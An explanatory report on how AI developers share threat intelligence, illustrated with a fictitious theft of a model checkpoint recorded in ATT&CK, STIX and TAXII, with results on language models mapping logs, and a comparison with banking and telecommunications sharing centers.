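# Threat intelligence sharing among AI developers: common formats, sharing centers and the obstacles

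## What threat intelligence is, and why AI developers would share it

Threat intelligence is analysed information about who attacks computer systems, how the attackers work, and which tools and infrastructure they use. Security teams use it to detect or prevent attacks. Banks, telephone companies and electricity suppliers have exchanged it for about 25 years through member organisations that each serve one industry. The companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, began their own formal exchange only in March 2025. The argument for sharing is that if the same attacker targets several of these companies, the first to notice can warn the rest.

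A real case illustrates the basic terms. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) reports that in May 2024 an outside source warned the company that a suspected China-based group, known to researchers as SweetSpecter, was sending malicious emails to OpenAI employees. The senders posed as ChatGPT users who needed help and attached a file called "some problems.zip". Anyone who opened its contents would have seen a list of ChatGPT error messages while malware running in the background gave the attackers control of the machine.

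The name of that attachment is an indicator, a concrete trace of an attack that others can search for in their own systems. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives other examples, such as the internet address of a server that controls malware, a suspicious domain name, or a file hash (a short string computed from a file's contents that in practice identifies that file alone). Some indicators concern AI itself. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the hashes of malicious model files that security researchers found on Hugging Face, a public site where developers exchange AI models. A lab that downloads models from the site can check its files against this list, although the list is short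 and few such cases are on record.

A technique is a method attackers use to reach a goal. SweetSpecter used spear phishing, which means sending a deceptive email written for a chosen recipient, in this case disguised as a customer complaint. The attackers could rename the attachment in a second, but switching from phishing to another technique would take more effort. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of techniques called ATT&CK, so that companies can refer to the same behaviour by the same identifier.

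Johnson and colleagues reserve the term "threat intelligence" for information that analysts have combined, interpreted or enriched until it can inform a decision, so a file name on its own does not qualify. OpenAI produced threat intelligence by examining the servers and addresses behind the emails. It found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure to ask about software vulnerabilities and debug code. The people phishing its staff were very likely also using its product, and OpenAI banned the accounts. Few other industries can observe their attackers both through the attacks and through the attackers' use of their products.

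The tip was valuable for the investigation that followed, but it did not prevent a break-in to corporate accounts, because OpenAI's filters had already stopped the messages. There is no sign that the warning came from a rival lab. OpenAI called the informant only "a credible source" and credited a picture of the email to Proofpoint, an email security company. SweetSpecter's earlier known targets were political bodies in the Middle East, Africa and Asia, so an exchange confined to AI companies might have had no information about the group. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), OpenAI similarly argued that AI developers' findings are most useful when they also reach hosting providers, social media platforms and independent researchers.

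### What AI developers protect, and from whom

An AI developer's most valuable asset is usually its model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. Developers also guard their code, their research methods and the personal data that users type into their products. Access to the model is also an asset, and an attacker can abuse it without breaking into anything.

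The main example is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, calls it an attack when someone uses it to capture a model's outputs, study its reasoning and build a different model from the result. In September 2026 three US agencies, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said that six China-based AI firms had run large-scale campaigns of this kind. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists the targets as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, the models of four competing developers. This is good evidence that the developers face common adversaries, though it does not establish that each of the six firms targeted all four.

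When Anthropic registered for a stock market listing in October 2026, it warned investors that state-backed hackers or its own insiders could reach its models, its other intellectual property and its users' data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies going public commonly disclose many possible risks, so the list alone proves little. But the filing, as quoted in Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026), also says that people have already sought jobs at Anthropic under false identities and that the company expects more of them. Warnings between labs would be useful here, since an impostor whom one company turns away can apply to the next.

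Insiders may also be genuine employees. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with trying to record confidential discussions, after company staff found a hidden recorder behind a conference room television, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. The allegations were unproven at the time, and the authorities had not publicly established any role for a foreign government. Even without knowing who was guilty, other labs could use a description of the device and its hiding place to search their own meeting rooms.

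It has also become harder for one company to work out alone who is attacking it. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated operation as a hint that a state was behind it. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) says the company's investigators can no longer rely on this, because AI has raised the skill of every class of attacker they studied. Other evidence, such as infrastructure that turns up in several attacks, has therefore become more important, but a single victim sees only its own part of that evidence.

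### Where sector centers come from

The organisations through which older industries share such evidence go back to Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63), which President Clinton signed in May 1998 to protect critical infrastructure: telecommunications, energy, banking, transport, water and emergency services. The Clinton Administration (1998) explained in a white paper that linking these systems by computer had exposed them to new kinds of attack, and that the government could not protect them without the companies that ran them. It paired each industry with a federal department, such as banking with the Treasury, and told officials to "strongly encourage" companies to set up an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC).

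Such a center was to gather reports from companies, analyse them, remove sensitive details, and pass the result to the industry and to a new warning center at the FBI. It would also pass government warnings to companies. Joining was voluntary, and members would decide how the center worked. The white paper describes one center, but each industry built its own, beginning in 1999. An existing coordinating body became the center for telecommunications in early 2000, according to NSTAC, the president's advisory committee on telecommunications security. Nineteen information technology companies announced a fourth center in January 2001, according to Nextgov's *IT firms unite to share security info* (2001).

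Unlike a regulator, a sector center cannot demand information or punish anyone. The Clinton Administration suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, as a partial model, and gave the center "non-regulatory and non-law enforcement missions". The center lacks these powers because a company that describes its own security failure to a regulator may be penalized for it, and it will say less to a center that can also impose penalties.

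A commercial vendor collects intelligence and sells it to customers, who don't have to contribute any themselves. A sharing center gets its information from the same members it serves, so what it can offer depends largely on what they are willing to share. In return, members hear from companies that have similar systems and often face the same attackers. Johnson and colleagues advise organisations to consider both vendors and sharing centers, along with government repositories and public sources.

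AI developers have something similar but narrower in the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, an issue brief published in May 2026, lists six companies in its sharing pilot: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, whose Grok was one of the four models that the US agencies later named as targets of distillation, was not among them.

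### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum wrote its brief because people often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. If a developer discovers that an intruder has copied a model's weights, for example, incident response is the work its engineers do to lock the intruder out, find out what was taken, and repair the systems. This happens under time pressure, and the affected company leads it, perhaps with outside lawyers and forensic consultants.

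The company may then have to notify a government body, which uses such reports for oversight. This incident reporting is formal, usually mandatory and one-way, and it begins only when an event meets a set definition. Under Anthropic's (2026) proposals for AI legislation, for example, the theft of a covered model's weights counts as a "Critical Safety Incident".

Information sharing means that the developer tells other labs which addresses the intruder used and how the intruder got in. It is normally voluntary, runs in many directions and doesn't require an incident. The Frontier Model Forum describes it as mostly proactive, with participants exchanging findings before an attack, although they can also use the same channel to warn each other during one. Phishing emails like those sent to OpenAI would meet few legal definitions of an incident if filters blocked them, but the next target would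 want to know about them.

The Frontier Model Forum warns against rules that would require a company to report a finding because it shared it, since companies would respond by sharing less. In slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, the Forum said that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. Its members are the companies that would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in keeping that duty narrow, which is a reason for caution about the Forum's advice on the scope of reporting. Sharing is distinct from reporting regardless of that interest. The companies have less reason to stress that even good sharing among developers leaves public authorities uninformed unless someone also reports.

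### What a warning is worth

Johnson and colleagues describe the purpose of sharing as allowing "one organization's detection to become another's prevention", a phrase they credit to the security specialist Tony Sager. To illustrate how much this could help, suppose that an attacker tries three labs in turn with the same methods, and that each lab independently has a 0.3 probability of detecting the attacker on its own. Suppose also that every detection reaches the other labs at once and always enables them to recognise the attacker. The 0.3 figure is illustrative, not measured.

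Without sharing, the third lab has a 0.30 chance of recognising the attacker. With sharing, it fails only if all three labs miss the attacker, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so its chance rises to about 0.66. The other rows of the table relax the assumptions about speed and constant methods.

| What happens | Calculation | Third lab's chance |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.3 | 0.30 |
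| Both earlier labs' warnings arrive in time and still fit | 1 − 0.7³ | 0.66 |
| The second lab's warning arrives too late | 1 − 0.7² | 0.51 |
| Both arrive in time, but half the time the attacker has changed methods and neither fits | 0.5 × 0.657 + 0.5 × 0.30 | 0.48 |
| The second lab's warning is late, and half the time the attacker has changed methods | 0.5 × 0.51 + 0.5 × 0.30 | 0.41 |

In the last row, the gain from sharing is less than a third of what it was in the ideal case. Both problems are plausible. A lab may discover an intrusion only after the attacker has moved on, and Johnson and colleagues note that attackers continually adapt their methods to avoid detection. How quickly a warning goes stale depends on its content. A new internet address costs an attacker almost nothing, whereas a new technique takes time to develop, so a warning about a technique should stay useful for longer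 than a list of addresses. AI may be narrowing that difference, since Anthropic reports that AI has sped up the development of attackers' capabilities. A stale warning has still done some good if it forced the attacker to start again.

Independence is a strong assumption too. If the three labs buy the same security products, they will tend to miss the same attacks. In the extreme case, where either all of them detect the attacker or none does, sharing adds nothing and the third lab stays at 0.30. Sharing helps most between companies that look for attackers in different ways.

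The benefits are also unequal. The first lab stays at 0.30 whatever the others do, the second rises to 0.51, and only the third reaches 0.66. If each lab is equally likely to be first, second or third, the average is about 0.49, well above 0.30. But a lab that receives intelligence and never shares any gets the same improvement while avoiding any drawbacks of sharing.

These obstacles to sharing are not new. In 1998 the Clinton Administration ordered studies of companies' liability when they share information, the effect of classification, and the protection of trade secrets, and AI developers now face much the same difficulties. Competition discourages a developer from describing an attack, because the description may also reveal its systems and failures to rivals. Liability is another deterrent, because a regulator or plaintiff can obtain a written account of a break-in. Classification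 limits what the government can share, because secret warnings can go only to people with a security clearance, and many of a company's foreign employees are not eligible for one.

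## How one intrusion is recorded and sent in a common format

If one AI developer emails another a plain description of an attack, somebody has to read it, copy out each address and work out where to search. The two companies may also use different words for the same thing. Security teams avoid much of this work by using the ATT&CK catalogue of attack techniques, the STIX file format for describing attacks and the TAXII protocol for sending the files. The following example shows how these fit together. The intrusion, companies, dates, addresses and account numbers are fictitious, but the technique numbers and formats are real.

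An attacker emails a researcher at an AI developer, Lab A, a link to an imitation of the company's sign-in page. The researcher enters a password and a one-time code. At 02:14 on 19 October 2026, the attacker uses them to sign in to the researcher's cloud account, lists the files in Lab A's cloud storage, and finds a checkpoint (a copy of a model's weights saved during training). The attacker copies the checkpoint to another account with the same cloud provider.

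Lab A's security staff notice the intrusion on 23 October and decide to warn Lab B, a competitor. In the provider's logs, they find the internet address the attacker used, 203.0.113.47, and the number of the account that received the checkpoint.

### Naming the steps with ATT&CK

ATT&CK classifies attackers' actions by purpose and method. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage, such as Initial Access or Exfiltration (getting data out). A technique is a method of achieving that goal and has an ID, such as T1566 for Phishing. Many techniques have sub-techniques, which are narrower methods whose IDs add a suffix, so phishing through a link is T1566.002.

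The catalogue has separate parts for company systems, mobile devices and industrial control systems. In version 20, released on 13 October 2026, the part for company systems has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month. MITRE also numbers attacker groups, malicious programs, campaigns and countermeasures, and links them to techniques. An analyst at Lab B who looks up T1078.004, the use of cloud accounts, in MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2020) also finds groups that have done it, ways to prevent it and advice on detecting it.

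Lab A's analyst could map the intrusion like this:

| What the attacker did | ATT&CK technique | Tactic | What a defender can look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed a link to a fake sign-in page | Spearphishing Link, T1566.002 | Initial Access | A click on an emailed link, then a visit to a new or lookalike domain |
| Signed in as the researcher | Cloud Accounts, T1078.004 | Initial Access | Sign-ins from places the user could not have reached in time |
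| Listed the stored files | Cloud Storage Object Discovery, T1619 | Discovery | Many listing requests in a short time, or from an unusual account |
| Read the checkpoint | Data from Cloud Storage, T1530 | Collection | A spike in file access by a new user or role |
| Copied it to an outside account | Transfer Data to Cloud Account, T1537 | Exfiltration | Sharing with, or transfers to, accounts the company does not own |

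The last column summarizes advice from the catalogue's entries, including MITRE's *Phishing* for the emailed link and *Data from Cloud Storage* (2019) for reading the checkpoint. The copying step is the easiest to overlook. MITRE's *Transfer Data to Cloud Account* (2019) explains that defenders who watch for large transfers out of the cloud may not be watching for transfers to another account at the same provider, which can travel over the provider's internal network.

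A reader can't tell from these five numbers that the stolen file was a model, because copying a checkpoint and copying a payroll spreadsheet are both recorded as T1537. MITRE keeps a companion catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks specific to AI.

MITRE revises ATT&CK roughly every six months, so identifiers can go out of date. All five in the table should still be valid in version 20, because its release notes list withdrawn techniques only for industrial control systems. MITRE also changes tactics. In April 2026 it split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April. The description of T1078.004 still used the old name after an edit in May. If Lab B's software filters warnings by tactic, it can miss a record that an analyst wrote under an older release. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense offers an editor that finds the mappings a new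 release affects, according to its *Get in Sync with ATT&CK* (2025).

Two competent analysts could fill in the table differently from the same release. MITRE's *Phishing* (2020) defines T1566 as sending messages to gain access to a victim's systems, typically by getting malicious code to run. In the constructed case, no malicious code ran, and the fake page only collected a password and a code. That fits T1598.003 in MITRE's *Phishing for Information* (2020), a sub-technique in which a fake website gathers information through web forms. Its tactic is Reconnaissance, not Initial Access. MITRE's examples for the parent technique include a group that phished for credentials. An analyst can still defend T1566.002, because the email gave the attacker the access that made the rest of the intrusion possible.

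The copying step can also be labeled in two ways. T1537 covers transfers to an attacker's account on the same service, while T1567.002 (*Exfiltration to Cloud Storage*) covers sending data to a cloud storage service over the internet. MITRE's examples blur this distinction, because those for T1537 include two groups that used tools for Mega, a file storage service, and do not mention that the victims kept their data there. If the attacker copied the checkpoint directly from one account to the other, a single command accounts for both T1530 and T1537, so one analyst may count five techniques where another counts four.

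If Lab A files fake sign-in pages under T1566 and Lab B files them under T1598, a search of their pooled records for either number returns only one lab's cases.

It is hard to say how often analysts disagree in practice. For *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on producing and sharing threat intelligence, two analysts labelled the same evidence independently and then settled every difference by discussion. The review reports the agreed labels but not how often the analysts had agreed before the discussion. Of the 18 practitioners it surveyed at five organisations, ten named matching events to techniques as a recurring difficulty, which is evidence that the problem exists but not of its size.

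Better measurements exist of software doing the mapping. Vasan and colleagues ran 49 malware samples in a sandbox, an isolated machine that logs what a program does. They gave 45 of the logs to three language models and asked which techniques the logs showed. They compared the models with Sigma, an open library of detection rules that its maintainers have tagged with ATT&CK techniques. The analysts labeled 254 techniques across the 45 logs. The F1 score combines the share of those techniques that a method found with the share of its answers that were right. A perfect score is 1.

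| Method | Correct techniques found, of 254 | Wrong techniques added | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma rules | 37 | 160 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 227 | 161 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 102 | 0.72 |
| GLM 5.2 | 186 | 74 | 0.72 |

The three models had nearly identical scores but different error rates. Claude Opus 4.8 found 89% of the techniques, but about 41% of its answers were wrong. GLM 5.2 found 73%, and only 28% of its answers were wrong. An analyst has to check the output in either case. All three models missed Masquerading (disguising something malicious as something legitimate) in the 21 logs that demonstrated it, and for ten techniques every model both missed real cases and reported false ones. So the models are familiar with the catalogue but have trouble judging whether a particular log supports a particular entry.

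Sigma's poor score makes the models look somewhat better than they are. Its rules are written for Windows event logs, so the researchers had to translate the sandbox logs into that form, and much of what the malware did left few of the events that the rules match in the translated logs. The test also involved malware on a single machine, while the attacker in the constructed case used only a real account and ordinary cloud commands. These scores are therefore at best a rough guide to how a model would do with Lab A's logs.

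### Writing the record in STIX

STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a standard for writing threat intelligence as linked objects that software can read. Each object has a type and a unique identifier, so any company can refer to exactly that object. OASIS, an industry standards body, approved version 2.1 in June 2021, building on specifications from the US Department of Homeland Security (OASIS, 2021).

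Lab A's analyst first has to decide which traces belong to the attacker. The logs for that night also contain addresses of the company's own staff and servers, and Lab B would gain nothing from searching for those. This selection is hard to automate. When Vasan and colleagues applied a simple rule that reported every trace in the sandbox logs, it returned all 1,472 real indicators together with 15,019 false ones. Claude Opus 4.8, the most precise model, returned 105 false indicators but found only 365 of the real ones. Missing an indicator loses one chance of detection, which is less harmful in a shared record than including a false one that sets off alarms at every company that loads it.

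The main part of a STIX indicator is its pattern, a short expression that specifies what to search for. For the attacker's address, the pattern is `[ipv4-addr:value = '203.0.113.47']`. Here `ipv4-addr` is the kind of thing to look for, an internet address, and `value` is the property to compare. The square brackets enclose the conditions a single observation must meet. An analyst can also add conditions about repetition and time. For example, `[ipv4-addr:value = '203.0.113.47'] REPEATS 5 TIMES WITHIN 600 SECONDS` matches only if the address appears five times within ten minutes.

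The following file is a complete STIX bundle, a container for sending objects together. It holds the indicator and a relationship that links it to an ATT&CK technique.

```json
{
  "type": "bundle",
  "id": "bundle--3f1c9a52-7d46-4b8e-9a10-6c2e5d8f4b71",
  "objects": [
    {
      "type": "indicator",
      "spec_version": "2.1",
      "id": "indicator--8b7e4c1d-2a95-4f63-b0d8-51e9a6c3f274",
      "created": "2026-10-24T09:00:00.000Z",
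      "modified": "2026-10-24T09:00:00.000Z",
      "name": "Address that copied cloud storage to an outside account",
      "pattern": "[ipv4-addr:value = '203.0.113.47']",
      "pattern_type": "stix",
      "valid_from": "2026-10-19T02:14:00.000Z",
      "valid_until": "2026-11-18T02:14:00.000Z",
      "object_marking_refs": [
        "marking-definition--f88d31f6-486f-44da-b317-01333bde0b82"
      ]
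    },
    {
      "type": "relationship",
      "spec_version": "2.1",
      "id": "relationship--c04d7e9b-6f38-4a12-8e57-9b1d3a6f20c5",
      "created": "2026-10-24T09:00:00.000Z",
      "modified": "2026-10-24T09:00:00.000Z",
      "relationship_type": "indicates",
      "source_ref": "indicator--8b7e4c1d-2a95-4f63-b0d8-51e9a6c3f274",
      "target_ref": "attack-pattern--d4bdbdea-eaec-4071-b4f9-5105e12ea4b6",
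      "object_marking_refs": [
        "marking-definition--f88d31f6-486f-44da-b317-01333bde0b82"
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

The creation date is when the analyst wrote the record, and `valid_from` is when the attacker first used the address at Lab A. The end date is optional, and the analyst chose 30 days here. Without an end date, the indicator never expires.

The relationship's target is an attack-pattern, the STIX object for a technique. Lab A does not have to write this object, because MITRE publishes the whole ATT&CK catalogue in STIX, and the long identifier above is MITRE's own for Transfer Data to Cloud Account. To a human reader it is just T1537. In MITRE's (2019) object, a list of external references connects the two. Leaving out a link to the technique's web page, the relevant entry is:

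```json
{ "source_name": "mitre-attack", "external_id": "T1537" }
```

Software that matches warnings by technique number should read the number from this field, not from the object's name or description. MITRE records the tactic in another field, as a phase in a sequence called "mitre-attack". For phishing links, the phase is "initial-access".

Lab A also wants to record who did it, but it does not know. STIX has two objects for this. A threat-actor is a person or organisation, while an intrusion-set is a cluster of activity that analysts believe has one organisation behind it, whether or not they can name it. Lab A's analyst creates an intrusion-set with a neutral name and links it to the five techniques with "uses" relationships. If Lab B later finds the same methods coming from a different address, it can attach that address to the same intrusion-set, and both labs can see the combined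 evidence. If someone identifies the attackers, a further relationship can attribute the intrusion-set to a threat-actor.

The links describe most of what happened in an intrusion, and software makes mistakes in them that a format check will not catch. Vasan and colleagues gave the three models an analyst's findings on four replayed intrusions and asked for STIX files. A standard software library could read every file, and each file included every technique and indicator from the findings. The correct number of links was 38. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 48, of which 14 were unsupported, GPT-5.5 wrote 67 with 29 unsupported, and GLM 5.2 wrote 73 with 35 unsupported. Some of the unsupported links tied one program's hash to a different program. A lab that acted on such a link could look for the wrong file or block a legitimate one.

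### Removing details and setting a handling label

Before Lab A shares anything, the analyst removes the researcher's name and email address, the names of internal machines, and anything else that identifies people or exposes the company's systems. In a survey by Vasan and colleagues, 17 of 18 practitioners named the exposure of such information as a difficulty, more than named any other. Removing it takes judgment because the attacker's machine names look like the victim's, and an internal address may be what reveals the attacker's route.

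How well the models removed identifying details depended on whether the researchers told them to put privacy or usefulness first. The researchers had planted 92 identifying values in four published incident reports. With privacy first, Claude Opus 4.8 removed all 92 and one detail it should have kept, but GPT-5.5 also removed 50 values that identified nobody. With usefulness first, Claude Opus 4.8 left 8 of the 92 in place and GPT-5.5 left 10. Vasan and colleagues conclude that a better model would not solve this problem, because somebody has to decide which details a shared report must keep.

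The analyst then chooses how widely the information may be shared. Security teams do this with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. Information labelled red is only for the individuals who receive it. Amber lets recipients share it within their organisation and with clients who need it to protect themselves, while amber+strict limits it to the organisation. Green lets them share it within their community, such as a sector's security teams, but not publish it. Clear sets no limit on sharing.

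Lab A has chosen amber, and both objects carry the identifier that STIX 2.1 reserves for that label, which begins "f88d31f6". The distinction between amber and amber+strict could matter a good deal among AI developers, since the "clients" of a company with a popular chatbot could include any member of the public. But STIX 2.1 has no identifier for amber+strict, which FIRST introduced in 2022, a year after OASIS approved the standard. OASIS has since published an extension that adds one, but the recipient's software must support it.

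The label is an instruction to people and does not stop a recipient from forwarding the file. It also affects how much a recipient can automate. Lab B can load an address labeled amber into a search system that its whole security team uses, but it could hardly do that with a red one, which only the named recipients may see.

### Sending, searching and reporting back

TAXII is a web protocol for exchanging STIX objects. A server, which a sharing center or one of the companies might run, holds collections of objects, and its operator decides who may read from or write to each. Lab A's software uploads the objects to a collection. Every few minutes, Lab B's software requests whatever has been added since its last request. The server replies with an "envelope" of objects and a note if there are more to fetch. The US government built its automated indicator feed on STIX and TAXII. Sharing platforms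 such as MISP, an open-source system with its own format, are another route, used by 10 of the 18 practitioners.

When the record arrives, Lab B's software has to turn the pattern into a search of Lab B's logs. The pattern gives an internet address but not which log to search. Amazon's cloud logs keep the address under `sourceIPAddress`, and Microsoft's sign-in logs keep it under `IPAddress`, so the software needs a translation table for every system that Lab B uses. It should also search further back than the record's start date, because Lab A could only record when the attacker first appeared in its own systems, and the attacker may have reached Lab B earlier.

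Some information can change meaning during import. According to EclecticIQ's manual *STIX 2.1 indicator*, the company's threat intelligence platform turns an indicator's labels, types and phases into free-form tags, which are harder to search reliably than fixed fields. It also uses the date the sender created the record as the estimated time of observation. Lab B's analysts would therefore see an estimated time of 24 October, five days after the attacker was active, although the platform keeps the start date in a separate field. Such problems are one reason to test products against each other. OASIS's working draft *STIX 2.1 Interoperability Document V0.1* (2021) sets out test cases for sharing indicators, sightings and handling labels, with separate requirements for software that writes records and software that reads them.

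Suppose Lab B finds that someone at 203.0.113.47 signed in to one of its cloud accounts twice on 17 October. Its software creates a sighting, a STIX object that refers to Lab A's indicator by its identifier and records when and how often Lab B saw the address. Lab B uploads the sighting, and Lab A's software collects it. Lab A now knows that it was not the only target and that the attacker was active at least two days before the theft. It can widen its own search and extend the indicator's end date. If Lab B searches and finds nothing, it can report that to Lab A as a sighting with a count of zero.

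Lab B may leave its name out of the sighting, but in a small group the other members may still be able to guess who sent it. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing pilot has six companies, so a member that receives an anonymous sighting can narrow the sender to the other five.

### How long each part stays useful

In 2013, the security analyst David Bianco proposed the pyramid of pain, which ranks indicators, the things defenders can detect, by how much trouble their detection causes an attacker. File hashes are at the bottom, followed by internet addresses, domain names, characteristic traces that an attacker leaves in networks and on machines, the attacker's tools, and, at the top, the attacker's techniques.

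Lab A could circulate a hash of its stolen checkpoint, so that anyone who came across the file could recognise it without having seen the weights before. But the hash no longer matches if the attacker changes one number in the file or saves it in another format. Internet addresses are easy to replace, and providers also reassign them. Within weeks, 203.0.113.47 might belong to an innocent customer, and a lab that still blocked it would get false alarms. The cloud account that received the checkpoint should remain useful as an indicator a little longer, because opening a new one usually means supplying new contact and payment details.

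Tools are harder to replace. MITRE's *Cloud Storage Object Discovery* (2021) names Pacu, Peirates and TruffleHog as programs that can list a victim's cloud storage. If Lab B learned to recognise the requests that one of them typically makes, the attacker would have to switch to another or write a new one. To avoid detection of the technique itself, the attacker would have to find the checkpoint without listing the storage, which requires inside knowledge, or get it out without using another cloud account, which may mean a large and conspicuous download.

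Bianco based his ranking on professional experience, not on measurements of how long each kind of indicator lasts, and some attackers use the same address for months. The order is still a reasonable default because it follows from how hard each item is for attackers to replace.

A technique stays useful longer than an address, but it is not more valuable to every recipient. Lab B can search for an address within minutes, without an analyst, and any match deserves attention while the indicator is fresh. A search for T1619 would also match Lab B's own researchers, who list files in cloud storage all day. MITRE recommends comparing each listing with the account's role, location and usual volume, but Lab B has to build and tune that comparison. A large lab with engineers to spare may get more from the technique, while a small one may get most of its protection from the address.

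A sender can do some of that work for the recipient. The pattern in a STIX indicator can be written in detection languages other than STIX's own, including Sigma, according to *Constructing STIX Indicator Patterns*, a guide from the security software vendor dogesec. Lab A could therefore send a rule that raises an alarm when anyone copies from storage to an account outside an approved list. Lab B would only have to supply its own list of accounts, and the rule would still work after the attacker changed address.

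### When a valid record is of little use

A technique number on a rule does not show how well the rule works. A case study of 144 Sigma rules for Windows security logs, in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts*, concludes that ATT&CK mappings alone do not show the depth or quality of detection. A second study, of the hacking group Volt Typhoon's behaviour, found that high coverage of techniques can hide gaps in how well the rules detect them. If Lab B receives Lab A's record, sees T1537 and ticks it off because it already has one rule with that number, the warning may have made Lab B less careful.

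A record can also satisfy every requirement of STIX and still be of little use to the recipient. Suppose Lab A had sent only the indicator, named it "Malicious IP", and left out the end date and the relationship. Lab B's software would accept the record, but its analysts would not know whether the address had sent emails, hosted the fake sign-in page or copied the checkpoint, so they would not know which logs to search first or when to stop. A record with only an attack-pattern for phishing would be even less useful, since every large company receives phishing emails daily.

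Software can also miss the most valuable detail if an analyst records it only in an indicator's description. For example, an analyst might write there, "copied the checkpoint to account 111122223333". A person at Lab B who reads that sentence can check whether any of Lab B's data has gone to the same account, but software that only searches for patterns will miss it. The analyst should create a second indicator with the pattern `[user-account:user_id = '111122223333']`, which is valid STIX. That pattern doesn't include which cloud provider issued the number, so someone at Lab B would still have to read the description.

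## Two sector centers run by competitors: banking and telecommunications

In the constructed case, Lab A and Lab B dealt with each other directly, and Lab B's staff had to interpret the records themselves. Banks share reports through a center, where analysts check them before other banks act on them. The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), a non-profit founded in 1999, had about 7,000 member organisations in 2016, according to Fortune (2016).

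### How a bank joins and reports

Under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, full membership is open to regulated financial firms and their trade associations. Companies that sell security products can take part, but they can't use the center's alert database or chat. FS-ISAC also keeps regulators out of its channels, except for staff who need the information to defend the regulator's own systems. It runs a separate forum, CERES, for central banks and supervisors.

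FS-ISAC vets each organisation before giving its employees accounts, although its published rules don't describe the checks. The organisation signs an agreement and names a primary contact, who decides which employees get access. Each employee must use two-factor authentication and may not share the account. The primary contact must immediately report when an employee with an account leaves the firm, because a former employee with a working login could read what other banks have reported.

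Suppose a bank notices emails that imitate its payroll supplier. An employee can enter the details in the SHARE alert database, send them to the center's analysts, or post them to a members' email list. Software confirms that the sender is a member, extracts the indicators, and compares them with commercial databases and earlier reports. An analyst assesses the submission, and the center alerts the members it concerns, such as those in one region. The alert does not name the bank unless the bank has explicitly agreed.

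The bank is therefore anonymous to other members but not to FS-ISAC. A forged report could lead hundreds of banks to block a legitimate address, and the center can guard against that only if it knows who sent the report. Knowing the sender also lets an analyst ask the bank follow-up questions.

Analysts also write longer reports on attackers and trends. FS-ISAC distributes all this through several channels, only one of which uses STIX. A firm's benefits depend on its fee tier, and FS-ISAC's *Member Benefits* lists nine tiers, based on a firm's industry and its assets or revenue.

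| Channel | What it carries | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated feed, as STIX over TAXII or through MISP | Indicators that members report, and vulnerabilities from an outside supplier | Included in the top four tiers, an extra charge in the next three, not offered in the lowest two |
| SHARE, the alert database | Alerts, and analysts' reports, usually as PDFs | Every tier, from one login in the lowest to an unlimited number in the highest |
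| CONNECT, the chat | Public news, advice on products and procedures, fraud, questions to peers | All employees of member firms |
| Regional threat calls, twice a month | Analysts' briefings, outside speakers, discussion of the sector's threat level | The top six tiers |

Only the indicators and vulnerabilities pass automatically between computers. Accounts of how an attacker worked, or what a victim would do differently, reach other banks as documents, chat messages or calls. This division makes some sense, since addresses become outdated sooner than descriptions of techniques. But it also means much of the center's information never reaches the members' software.

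### Keeping members to the rules

FS-ISAC treats every unlabeled submission as amber, which it defines more narrowly than FIRST does. A member may pass amber information to employees who need it and to service providers whose contracts oblige them to keep it confidential, but not to its customers. AI developers could adopt the same definition instead of waiting for software that supports amber+strict.

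FS-ISAC enforces the labels through its contract with members, which also binds former members. If one member accuses another of breaking the rules, the dispute goes to binding arbitration in New York, Paris or Singapore, depending on where the parties are. Neither side may reveal that the arbitration took place unless both agree or the law requires it. This spares an accused bank public embarrassment, but other members may never learn who leaked the information.

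Because the members compete, the rules also limit what they may discuss. Members may not discuss prices, sales, terms or business plans, or recommend boycotting a supplier. FS-ISAC's board can expel a member that breaks these antitrust rules and keep the rest of its annual fee. CI-ISAC, an Australian center that serves several industries, has a broader rule. Its *CI ISAC Operating Rules v6.0* (2026) prohibits participants from taking any competitive advantage from what they learn there. A violation would be difficult to prove, since a company rarely records where an idea came from.

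Banks may accept these limits more easily than other companies would. Jason Witty, then chief information security officer of U.S. Bank, said in American Banker's *A Glimmer of Hope for Cyberthreat Data Sharing* that banks had long ago realised that "we don't compete on safety and soundness". A break-in at one bank can also make customers nervous about the others.

### Soltra and the early use of STIX

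In 2014 FS-ISAC and the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), a user-owned company that processes securities trades, formed a joint venture, Soltra, to automate sharing. Soltra's chief executive said in the founding announcement, carried by Dark Reading, that firms took an average of seven hours to evaluate each threat because most information reached them manually from unconnected sources. Soltra had a product to promote, but its customers described a similar problem. Witty said that a day's material from FS-ISAC would fill four reams of paper if printed, and that it often came late or without enough context to show whether it mattered.

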